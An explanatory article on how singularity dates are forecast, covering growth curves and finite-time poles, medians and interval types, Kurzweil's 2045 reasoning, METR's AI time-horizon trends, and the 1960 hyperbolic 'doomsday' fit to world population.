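# Forecasting the date of a technological singularity: how medians and intervals are built, and why they are fragile

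## What a singularity date claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technological progress, or the resulting economic growth, speeds up so much that human life changes beyond recognition in a short time. In most versions, the cause is artificial intelligence (AI). Machines that can design better machines start a feedback loop that soon becomes too fast for people to keep up with. A singularity date is the year a forecast gives for this event, usually with a range of years around it. The best-known date is 2045, forecast by the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

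The term "singularity" goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technological progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. He argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) traces today's warnings of human extinction to a 1983 essay by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. Vinge stressed instead that the arrival of minds greater than our own would be as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and that the world after it would be beyond human understanding.

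Ulam's acceleration, Good's machine and Vinge's horizon need not arrive in the same year, or even in the same century.

### The events behind the word

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg collected nine meanings of the term from the literature and named people who hold them. What a forecast date claims depends on which meaning the forecaster uses.

| Meaning | Some proponents | What a date would mark |
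|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Kurzweil, Smart | A chosen level on a rising curve |
| B. Self-improving technology | Flake | The start of a feedback loop |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Good, Yudkowsky | Smarter systems rapidly making themselves smarter still |
| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Singularity Institute | The first smarter-than-human intelligence |
| E. Prediction horizon | Vinge | The point past which present knowledge is no guide |
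| F. Phase transition | Turchin, Heylighen | A new form of organisation, such as posthuman successors |
| G. Complexity disaster | Sornette, West | A crisis of instability |
| H. Inflexion point | Modis | The moment when acceleration turns into slowing down |
| I. Infinite progress | Few, if any | The year in which a curve becomes infinite |

Many writers, including Vinge, use several of these meanings at once. Some are also hard to date. Accelerating change has no natural date, so the forecaster has to choose a level and call the crossing of it the singularity. An inflexion point may already have passed. Sandberg cites a study of the history of physics by D. J. LePoire in which the fitted curve has its midpoint, the time of fastest progress, in 1925. Kurzweil's 2045 dates a different kind of event, the crossing of a future level on a curve that keeps rising.

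Economists tend to use a growth rate instead. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015) defines the singularity as the year in which annual economic growth crosses 20%. It also uses the word for the point at which superintelligent computers make humans economically superfluous, which is a different event. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) examines growth of world output above 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra forecasts "transformative AI", meaning AI that drives world output to grow at about 20–30% a year.

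Other forecasters predict when machines will be able to do a given share of tasks. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Davidson and Cotra did this research, distinguishes the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks from the point when it could automate all of them. The number of years between the two also has to be forecast.

Some people think the singularity has begun. In February 2025 Elon Musk said that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity", and in June Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that we were past the event horizon. An event horizon is a point of no return, so someone could accept both statements and still expect 20% growth only decades later, or never.

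### Growth curves and the pole

Whether a forecast contains an infinite value depends on the shape of the curve behind it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) starts from a standard equation in which a quantity A grows at the speed kA^r, where k is a constant and the exponent r sets how strongly the size of A feeds back into its own growth. At r = 0, the speed never changes and growth is linear. At r = 1, the speed is proportional to the size, so A grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. Above 1, the percentage rises as A gets larger, and growth is hyperbolic. Logistic growth needs an extra term for crowding or scarcity. It starts nearly exponential, then slows and levels off below a ceiling.

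The curves in the table all start at 1 and grow at first by about 0.1 a year. The hyperbola has r = 2, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Year | Linear | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | no value |
| 20 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 7.4 | no value |
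| 50 | 6.0 | 9.4 | 148 | no value |

A fitted curve's pole is the finite date at which it becomes infinite, which is year 10 for the hyperbola here. The hyperbola takes 5 years to double the first time, 2.5 the second and 1.25 the third, and because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many take 10 years in total. The exponential takes 6.9 years for every doubling, so a hundred doublings take almost 700 years and it never reaches infinity. In general, if A grows at a positive rate f(A), the time it takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting value to infinity. The curve has a pole exactly when that integral is finite.

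Growth can be faster than any exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. If A grows at a speed of A × log(A), its percentage growth rate rises without limit and A grows as a double exponential, but A is still finite in every year. Ord points out that Kurzweil preferred this form because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

The equation also assumes that improvements feed back instantly. Ord discusses a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which digital researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the pole falls at the end of year four. If no round can take less than three months, because chips need manufacturing, the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start by the end of year four and then speed up sixteenfold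 every year. Growth is still extraordinary, but there is no longer a pole. Ord considers this the normal case, since it seems very unlikely that anyone could shrink the time for one round of improvement towards zero.

Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. Ord is not sure that any researcher in the field does, and Sandberg compares such poles to the singularities in theories of gravity, which mark the limits of the theory. A pole is best read as a year before which the equation must stop holding, because something it leaves out becomes dominant.

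A single curve can therefore yield several singularity dates. Davidson reports a fit to world output since 10,000 BCE that reaches infinity by 2047. A simplified version is a plain hyperbola that reaches infinity at the start of 2047. Its growth rate at any moment is 1 divided by the number of years left, so growth passes 20% a year at the start of 2042 and 30% during 2043. Three forecasters using the same data and equation could announce 2042, 2043 and 2047 if they defined the singularity as 20% growth, 30% growth and infinite output respectively. A fourth, who expects output to keep growing exponentially at 3% a year, would say that none of these events will ever happen. That forecaster could still give a threshold date, the date on which a growing quantity reaches a chosen level, because exponential growth eventually passes any level.

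### Medians and percentiles

Most forecasters spread their probability over many years. The date they publish is usually the median, the date by which they put the chance of the event at 50%. Similarly, the 10th percentile is the date by which they put the chance at 10%, and the years from the 10th to the 90th percentile make up an 80% forecast interval.

Davidson reports Cotra's estimates for transformative AI as about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100, which puts the median at about 2050 and the 80th percentile at about 2100. The remaining 20% covers both arrival after 2100 and no arrival at all, and the two estimates don't show how it is divided between them. Such distributions are also lopsided, so although the 80th percentile is fifty years after the median, the forecast can't be written as "2050 plus or minus 50". That range would begin in 2000, which had already passed.

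The median need not be the most likely single year. Nor is it the average of the possible dates, which can lie much later.

### Four kinds of plus or minus

A range of years around a singularity date can show variation in the sample of data, the course of events, the person answering, or the assumption. The quickest way to tell these four kinds of range apart is to identify which of these varies.

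A confidence interval belongs to a number estimated from data, such as the pole of a fitted curve. Suppose an analyst reports a pole of 2047 with a 95% confidence interval of five years either way. The 95% means that if the procedure were repeated on fresh samples, 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true pole, provided that the quantity follows the fitted equation. If it does not, there is no true pole, and a narrow interval is no reason to trust the date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and put its pole on Friday 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes, a month before that date, that the population is still finite.

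With a forecast interval the probability attaches to the event itself: the forecaster, or the model, gives an 80% or 90% chance that it will fall within these dates. This range can be wide even when there is nothing left to estimate. Li and colleagues study a model in which improvements to AI arrive at random moments and each one makes the next come sooner. In one version every improvement doubles the system's capability, and the expected wait for the first is 4.5 months. The mean time to the explosion is then 19 months, but the 90% forecast interval runs from about 10 months to about 32. All of that width comes from luck in the timing, because the model's parameters are known exactly and a confidence interval for them would have no width at all. (Li and colleagues offer such figures as illustrations, not as forecasts of AI.)

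The spread of experts' median dates measures how far the experts agree, rather than how uncertain each of them is. If nine experts give medians between 2040 and 2050, each may still privately hold an 80% interval that starts in 2030 and has no end. They may also agree because they have all read the same papers, in which case nine answers carry little more information than one.

A range across scenarios comes from changing an assumption and rerunning the calculation. In a fuller version of Solomonoff's model that Sandberg works through, the date depends on the rate of spending on AI. The model reaches its pole after about 4½ years at the highest rate he tries, 11 years at a tenth of that rate, and 21½ years at a hundredth. "Between 4 and 22 years" is a fair summary of these results, but it has no probability attached, and a fourth spending rate could easily give a date outside it. The "plus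 or minus 20 years" that Nordhaus gives for one extrapolated date is also a range across scenarios, because it depends on which years of data go into the regression.

### Leaving room for never

A distribution over singularity dates has to allow for the possibility that no singularity ever happens, so the probabilities of all the years together may add up to well under 100%. Davidson reviewed the economics and finds both explosive growth and stagnation plausible this century. In the model of Li and colleagues, the explosion is certain if the exponent on capability is above 1 and never happens otherwise, and randomness changes only the timing. Under this model, a forecaster who puts 40% on an exponent of 1 or less has 60% to spread across all future years.

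The probability of "never" depends on the event. It should be close to 1 for literally infinite progress, while for 20% growth it is an open question. It should be lower for a machine that outperforms humans at most tasks than for one that also transforms the economy, because the second event requires the first.

The probability given to "never" also moves the median. For example, a forecaster might give "never" 30% and think that, if the event happens at all, there is a 50% chance of it by 2045 and a 72% chance by 2060. The unconditional chance by 2045 is then 70% of 50%, or 35%, and it reaches 50% only around 2060. The median is 2045 conditional on the event happening, and about 2060 unconditionally. Some surveys report only the conditional median. If "never" gets more than 50%, there is no unconditional median date.

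The mean is much more fragile. Any probability that the event never happens, even 1%, makes the average wait infinite, because "never" counts as an infinite wait. Li and colleagues show that averaging over only the cases in which the event does happen does not always solve the problem.

The reason is easiest to see without the randomness. At the growth rate that Li and colleagues use for illustration, an exponent of 1.39 gives a pole after about 17 months. If the excess over 1 is a tenth as large, so that the exponent is 1.039, the wait is ten times as long, about 14 years. At 1.0039 it is 139 years. Now suppose the exponent is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 1.78. Values ten times closer to 1 are ten times rarer, but their waits are ten times longer. Each tenfold step toward 1 therefore adds the same amount to the average, and there are infinitely many steps, so the mean wait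 is infinite even though every case has a finite date. The median is still 17 months, because half of the exponents lie above 1.39 and half below. Cutting the distribution off at some distant year would make the mean finite, but its value would depend on the year chosen.

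## Extending an exponential trend to a threshold

The simplest way to produce a singularity date is to calculate when an exponential trend will pass a chosen threshold, since exponential growth eventually passes any level. The forecaster picks a quantity that stands for technological progress, such as computing power per dollar, and measures how fast it grows. They then pick a threshold to stand for the singularity and solve for the date.

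If the quantity is at level Q today and grows at a constant rate g, its level after t years is Q × e^(gt). Setting this equal to the threshold K and taking logarithms gives the waiting time:

t = ln(K / Q) / g

Here g is the continuous growth rate, the natural logarithm of the factor by which the quantity multiplies each year. A quantity that doubles every year grows by 100% a year, but its g is ln 2, or about 0.69. Using 1.00 in the formula instead makes the calculated wait 31% too short.

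Counting doublings gives the same answer and is often easier. Suppose the threshold is a million times the present level and the quantity doubles every year. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, so the wait is about 20 years.

### How errors in the inputs move the date

The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the threshold, so even a huge error in the threshold has a limited effect. If the right threshold is 1,000 times higher than the forecaster thought, the quantity needs ten more doublings and the wait in the example becomes 30 years, while a threshold 1,000 times lower makes it 10 years. An error in the present level has the same effect in the opposite direction. The size of the shift depends on the growth rate. If each doubling takes two years, a 1,000-fold error moves the date by 20 years.

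An error in the growth rate has a different effect, because g is in the denominator. If growth is 20% faster than measured, a 20-year wait becomes about 17 years, and if it is 20% slower, the wait becomes 25 years, so the band extends three years on the early side and five on the late side. An error of 50% either way gives a band from 13 to 40 years, and if the plausible growth rates go down to zero, the band has no latest date. The error in years also grows in proportion to the wait. The same 20% turns a forecast of 2 years into 1.7 to 2.5, and a forecast of 100 years into 83 to 125.

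For small, independent errors, the standard deviation of the waiting time is roughly

√[(s / g)² + (t × r)²]

where s is the standard deviation of ln(K / Q) and r is that of the growth rate, as a fraction of g. In the example, a threshold uncertain by a factor of ten (s = 2.3) contributes 3.3 years, a growth rate uncertain by 20% contributes 4, and the two together give 5.2. This shortcut produces a symmetrical band, so when the growth rate is very uncertain it is better to put high and low values through the original formula.

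None of these bands covers the possibility that g changes before the quantity reaches the threshold.

### Kurzweil's 2045

Kurzweil published his calculation in *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs it from the book. The growing quantity is computing power, in computations per second (cps), and the argument runs as follows:

1. One human brain performs about 10¹⁶ cps, and all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶.
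2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ cps.
3. The world spent over $10¹¹ a year on computation when Kurzweil wrote, and will spend $10¹² a year by 2030. That is enough to buy a billion (10⁹) lots of $1,000.
4. Each year's new hardware will then supply at least 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ cps, as much as all human brains. Kurzweil does not call this the singularity, because he thinks it too small an expansion of our intelligence.
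5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps. At the same spending, each year's new hardware will supply 10³⁵ cps, a billion times as much as all human brains. This is his threshold, and it gives 2045.

Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) points out that Kurzweil never explains why the multiple should be a billion rather than a million or a trillion. AI Impacts thinks the figure might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened. But it sees no reason why adding computation equal to humanity's every year, in the early 2030s, would not be disruptive enough.

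Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ cps per $1,000 between about 2032 and 2045 takes 30 doublings in 13 years, or about one every five months. In the table, one input changes at a time and everything else stays as Kurzweil has it.

| Input changed | Threshold date |
|---|---|
| None | 2045 |
| Multiple of human brain capacity is 1 | 2032 |
| Multiple is a million | 2041 |
| Multiple is a trillion | 2049 |
| A brain performs 10¹⁹ cps, not 10¹⁶ | 2049 |
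| Yearly spending is $10¹³ | 2044 |
| Yearly spending is $10¹¹ | 2046 |
| $1,000 buys only 10¹⁵ cps in 2032 | 2048 |
| Computing per dollar doubles every year after 2032 | 2062 |
| Computing per dollar doubles every two years after 2032 | 2092 |

Kurzweil's threshold of a billion is arbitrary, but the growth he projects is so fast that changing the threshold by a factor of 1,000 moves the date by only about four years. With a doubling every two years, the same change would move the date by 20 years.

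The pace is also the input that has proved least accurate. On Kurzweil's path, $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁶ cps in 2023. According to Letters from Prometheus, his own data put the real figure two orders of magnitude lower, at around 10¹⁴. The same essay gives 10¹⁹ cps as the very most that $1,000 will buy by 2045, with 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ much more likely. If growth from 2023 is just fast enough to reach 10¹⁹ by 2045, and continues at that rate, $1,000 will buy Kurzweil's 10²⁶ cps in about 2076. If growth is only fast enough to reach 10¹⁶ by 2045, the date is about 2155, and if it is only fast enough to reach 10¹⁵, the date is about 2287.

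Kurzweil's assumption had some support in the data of its time. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated that the world's computing capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold over the next seven years and 130-fold over the seven after that. This acceleration did not continue, but Letters from Prometheus calculates that if it had, it would have led to about 10³⁵ cps a year by the mid-2040s.

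Kurzweil's other forecasts have tended to fail in the same way. Volunteers from the online forum LessWrong assessed predictions he made in 1999, and judged 42% of 172 predictions for 2009 and 24% of 105 predictions for 2019 to be true. Many of the predictions that failed for 2009 had come true by 2020, so he was often right about the direction of change but expected it too soon. Overestimating the growth rate would produce this pattern, including the lower accuracy at longer range.

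A bigger gap in the argument is software. Kurzweil agrees that hardware is not enough, and expects research on the brain to supply the rest, because brain scanners and databases are improving exponentially too. AI Impacts objects that he never measures this progress in years or compares it with progress in hardware, so nothing in the calculation shows that the software will be ready in time. (It also notes that he counts the hardware produced each year rather than the total in use, but the difference is small if hardware lasts only a few years.)

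The forecast also assumes that growth in computing power will change human life. Kurzweil expected economic effects well before 2045. In an essay of January 2001, he argued that the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a blog post from an American think tank, takes this to imply growth of at least 3.5% from about 2002 and checks it against real GDP up to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic recession. Letters from Prometheus finds that US productivity growth slowed, from 112% between 1950 and 1984 to 73% between 1985 and 2019.

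Kurzweil answers in a 2024 sequel that GDP leaves out most of the value of digital products. The computer he used as a student cost MIT $3.1 million in 1963 and added that much to GDP, while a smartphone hundreds of thousands of times more powerful adds a few hundred dollars. FAI replies that if he is right, human-level AI may not show up in GDP either. Computing power could then cross Kurzweil's threshold in 2045 without bringing the 20% growth that Nordhaus calls a singularity.

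### METR's time horizon

More recent forecasts extend a measure of what AI systems can do. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has each AI model attempt every task several times and fits a curve to the results:

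chance of success = 1 / [1 + (L / h)^β]

Here L is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of 16 hours means that the model is expected to complete half of the tasks that take a human 16 hours, not that it can work alone for that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and that the human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who already knows the project.

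In May 2026 METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". A forecaster might choose a threshold of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, which is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings. METR (2026) published three doubling times in January, and each gives a different date.

| First year of data | Doubling time | Wait | Threshold date, counting from May 2026 |
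|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 years | Early 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.5 years | Late 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 1.7 years | Early 2028 |

The 16-hour figure is a lower bound, so all three dates would be earlier if the true horizon were longer. The dates are for a 2,000-hour task, so a forecaster who calls one of them a singularity date still has to argue that the ability to do such a task would set off a singularity.

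The doubling times differ because horizons grew more slowly before 2024 than after it. The longest series begins with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so its trend line averages the slow and fast years, while the fit that starts in 2024 includes only the fast ones. Which fit to extend depends on whether the recent pace will last, which cannot be determined from the regression. The 89-day figure is also based on at most eleven models, and METR gives no confidence interval for it. For the fit that starts in 2023, the interval is 107 to 161 days, which gives a wait of 2.0 to 3.1 years.

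The choice of tasks also affects the trend. METR had just enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new suite made the trend steeper because it lowered the estimates for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5, from 2025, by 55%.

A doubling also doesn't represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon in METR's January table was about 3.5 minutes, so trend lines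 that begin with models of that strength include the easy stretch. This may explain some of the fast growth they show. If so, the remaining doublings will come more slowly.

#### The March correction and the 16-hour limit

In March 2026 METR corrected its curve-fitting procedure, which had penalised steep curves and so made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, and a shallower curve through those results falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the model's horizon was overestimated. METR (2026) reports that the fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones.

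The 16-hour reading came after the fix, but the doubling times in the table came before it. The fix probably has little effect on them. On the new suite, the horizon doubled six times, from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Cutting the last figure by 20% removes a third of a doubling and lengthens the doubling time from 89 days to about 94. The wait for a 2,000-hour task would then be 1.8 years instead of 1.7.

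METR's warning in May that readings above 16 hours are unreliable points to a broader shortage of tasks that the best models fail. METR needs enough of these tasks to locate the length at which a model fails half the time. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. Only 31 took 8 hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those; the rest were estimates.

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) explains that the model's ability was hard to bound from above because it solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

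With so few failures on long tasks, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. In one check, METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. This improved the model's results, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to allow for a few odd failures on easy tasks and could drop more steeply. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public cut the estimate to just over 7 hours. Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried also lowered the 50% horizons of recent models. One of the method's main authors had already warned in January, in a note from METR (2026), that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

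An error in the present level shifts a threshold date only modestly. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which puts a 2,000-hour task between 8.6 and 4.9 doublings away. That difference moves the date by about 11 months at 89 days per doubling, and by two years at 196 days. Unreliable readings cause larger errors when they are used to fit the trend line, because the latest points strongly influence its slope.

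METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, so a new forecast should start from its November 2026 update rather than the lower bound from May. In the title of the accompanying report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising *MIT Technology Review* coverage, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at work requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

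#### Which tasks, and how reliably

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most work. At 80% success, Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon is about 4 hours, so a 2,000-hour task is nine doublings away, rather than seven at 50% success.

The type of task can matter more. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found doubling times of between two and six months for science questions, mathematics contests and software. At those rates, seven doublings would take between 14 and 42 months. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Each tenfold difference shifts the forecast date by ten months at the 89-day doubling time and by 1.8 years at the 196-day one.

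Data from inside AI companies suggest that AI performs well below its benchmark level on ordinary research work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that AI completes real tasks with 80% success at lengths of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Going from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours requires 13 doublings, which would take 3.1 years at METR's fastest doubling time and 6.9 at its slowest, but Naam argues that OpenAI's real-world horizon is growing much more slowly than METR's trend.

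OpenAI's figures suggest faster growth at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Because the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, the length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate at least roughly doubled in seven months. That is compatible with METR's slowest doubling time and perhaps with the faster ones. The growth rate, like the present level, seems to depend on how reliable the forecaster wants the system to be.

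#### Whether the growth rate will stay constant

METR fits an exponential because it matched the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. There are signs the rate has changed since. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's index of its models' capabilities has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor, a wait of 3.7 years would shrink to 2.0 years, with a range of 1.3 to 2.5 years across the confidence interval.

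Whether the faster growth will last depends on its cause. As of October 2026, METR attributes most of it to AI's own contribution to research and is confident that faster scaling of training compute was not responsible. If METR is right, the growth rate could keep rising. Naam thinks that much of the speed-up came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which can happen only once. He cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check who is right.

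## Dates drawn from the long history of population and output

A fitted hyperbola goes to infinity at a finite date, so forecasters can take a date from it without choosing a threshold, as they must with an exponential trend. This makes it attractive to those who use the longest available records, which cover world population and world output. For most of the past two thousand years, the growth rates of both rose as they got larger.

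### Finding a pole with a straight line

Suppose a population N grows at a speed proportional to its own square:

dN/dt = cN²

Its growth rate is the speed divided by N, which is cN, so a population twice as large grows by twice the percentage each year. The pole is easiest to find by following 1/N instead of N. By the chain rule, 1/N changes at a speed of −(dN/dt)/N², which equals −c by the equation above. So 1/N falls in a straight line, by the same amount every year, and N becomes infinite in the year that line reaches zero.

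World population passed 2 billion in 1927 and 3 billion in 1960. Counting in billions, 1/N fell from 1/2 to 1/3, a drop of 1/6 in 33 years. The 1/3 that remained was twice as large as that drop, so at the same pace it would take another 66 years to disappear, which puts the pole in 2026. For any two readings, N₁ in year t₁ and N₂ in year t₂, the line gives

pole = t₂ + (t₂ − t₁) × N₁ / (N₂ − N₁)

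The feedback need not be exactly a square. If the speed is cN^r with r above 1, the quantity that falls in a straight line is 1/N^(r−1), and the wait until the pole is

wait = 1 / [(r − 1) × g]

where g is the growth rate at the moment the wait begins. With growth of 2% a year, the pole is 50 years away if r = 2, 100 years away if r = 1.5 and 500 years away if r = 1.1. The present growth rate can be read from a few years of data, but r describes how growth has changed with size, which takes a much longer record. That is why these forecasts reach so far back.

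### The doomsday forecast of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, applied this reasoning to world population. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. The three authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, suggested that a species able to communicate might do the opposite. People can form coalitions until humanity acts as a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may play better. The growth rate should then rise with N. They wrote it as a₀N^(1/k), which leads to

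N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the pole. They called it "doomsday".

They found 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding any that seemed to be copied from one another. They left the 1958 figure out of the calculation and fitted the three constants by least squares:

- t₀ = AD 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

With k this close to 1, the curve is almost exactly the plain hyperbola of the straight-line method. The point 0.87 of the way through 2026 falls on Friday, 13 November. This famous date is best taken as a joke, because an estimate with an error of five and a half years is too imprecise to forecast a weekday.

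The article does not give a confidence level for the ± 5.50. The figure reflects the scatter of the estimates around the curve, typically about 7%, and therefore how precisely they determine t₀ if the equation is right. The article considers the extrapolation safe because it goes only 4% beyond the last observation. It calculates that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

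Their margin of error did not cover the possibility that population would stop following the equation. The article's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. On the last page, they argue that people should prevent this with a control mechanism (a "peoplo-stat") that would cut the average number of children per family to just above two.

### What happened instead

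In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism that explains both why the hyperbola fitted and why it stopped fitting. As Johansen and Sornette summarise it in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), more people have more ideas, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population. Better technology raises output. For most of history output per person stayed near subsistence, so extra output turned into extra people. Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which is the case r = 2.

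The link from output to population growth broke down in the twentieth century. Roodman (2020) writes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that women in most of the world have been having fewer children as living standards have risen. He says that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. With r = 2, growth of 2.1% implies a pole 48 years away, and half that rate implies one 95 years away.

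In the table, the straight line is redrawn through each pair of population milestones. The last column gives the population that the 1960 curve implies for the later year in each pair.

| Milestones (billions) | Years | Pole | Years left at the later milestone | 1960 curve (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1804, 1927 | 2050 | 123 | 1.9 |
| 2 and 3 | 1927, 1960 | 2026 | 66 | 2.8 |
| 3 and 4 | 1960, 1974 | 2016 | 42 | 3.6 |
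| 4 and 5 | 1974, 1987 | 2039 | 52 | 4.7 |
| 5 and 6 | 1987, 1999 | 2059 | 60 | 6.8 |
| 6 and 7 | 1999, 2011 | 2083 | 72 | 12 |
| 7 and 8 | 2011, 2022 | 2099 | 77 | more than 40 |

In the 48 years from 1974 to 2022, the estimated pole moved 83 years later. Each additional billion people since 1974 has taken between 11 and 13 years, so growth has been roughly linear, and a linear trend has no pole. The two-point formula still gives one, and its date is later each time. The estimate was earlier than the published error range by 1974 and later than that range by 1987.

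The formula has also become more sensitive to small errors. A one-year error in the date of the later milestone shifts the pole by N₂ / (N₂ − N₁) years, which is three years for the line through 2 and 3 billion and eight years for the line through 7 and 8 billion.

Comparing the forecast with total population would have been a slow way to find a problem. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, points out that in 1994, halfway to the date, the population was ahead of the formula. Very fast growth in the 1960s and 1970s had created that lead, and it took decades of slowing growth to erase it. The problem was visible earlier in the growth rate, which has to keep rising on a hyperbola but had been falling since 1968.

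### Adding oscillations

Forty years after the doomsday article, Johansen and Sornette repeated the exercise with population figures for the years 0 to 1998, estimates of world output and several stock-market indices. They found that a simple fit could not determine the date of the pole, because very different curves matched the data almost equally well. When they fixed the pole at 2030, 2040 or 2050, all three curves captured the recent acceleration, and a later pole fit recent centuries better but early ones worse. When they estimated the date by computer instead, the pole for population fell in 2078, half a century after von Foerster's.

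They then added a wave to the curve, with swings that get shorter as the pole approaches so that they are evenly spaced in the logarithm of the time remaining. Physicists see patterns like this before some materials break, and the two authors had reported them before stock-market crashes. The wave cut the typical error of the population fit to about a quarter and moved the best date to 2056. A second solution of the same equation gave 2079.

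Their published date is 2052 ± 10. To get the range, they refitted the wavy curve to eight versions of the population data: the original series, one with an extra figure for 1999, three that dropped the first one, two or three points, and three that dropped the last one, two or three. Seven versions gave dates within the range. They set aside the eighth, which ended in 1970, because its result was clearly different. The ± 10 is therefore a range across scenarios, with no probability attached. It also excludes the dates from their simpler equation (2078) and their second solution (2079). Choosing a different equation would have changed the date more than changing the data did.

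The wavy fit to the Dow Jones index put its pole at 2053, which the authors regarded as striking agreement. The fit also predicted that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, but the Dow ended 2020 at about 30,600.

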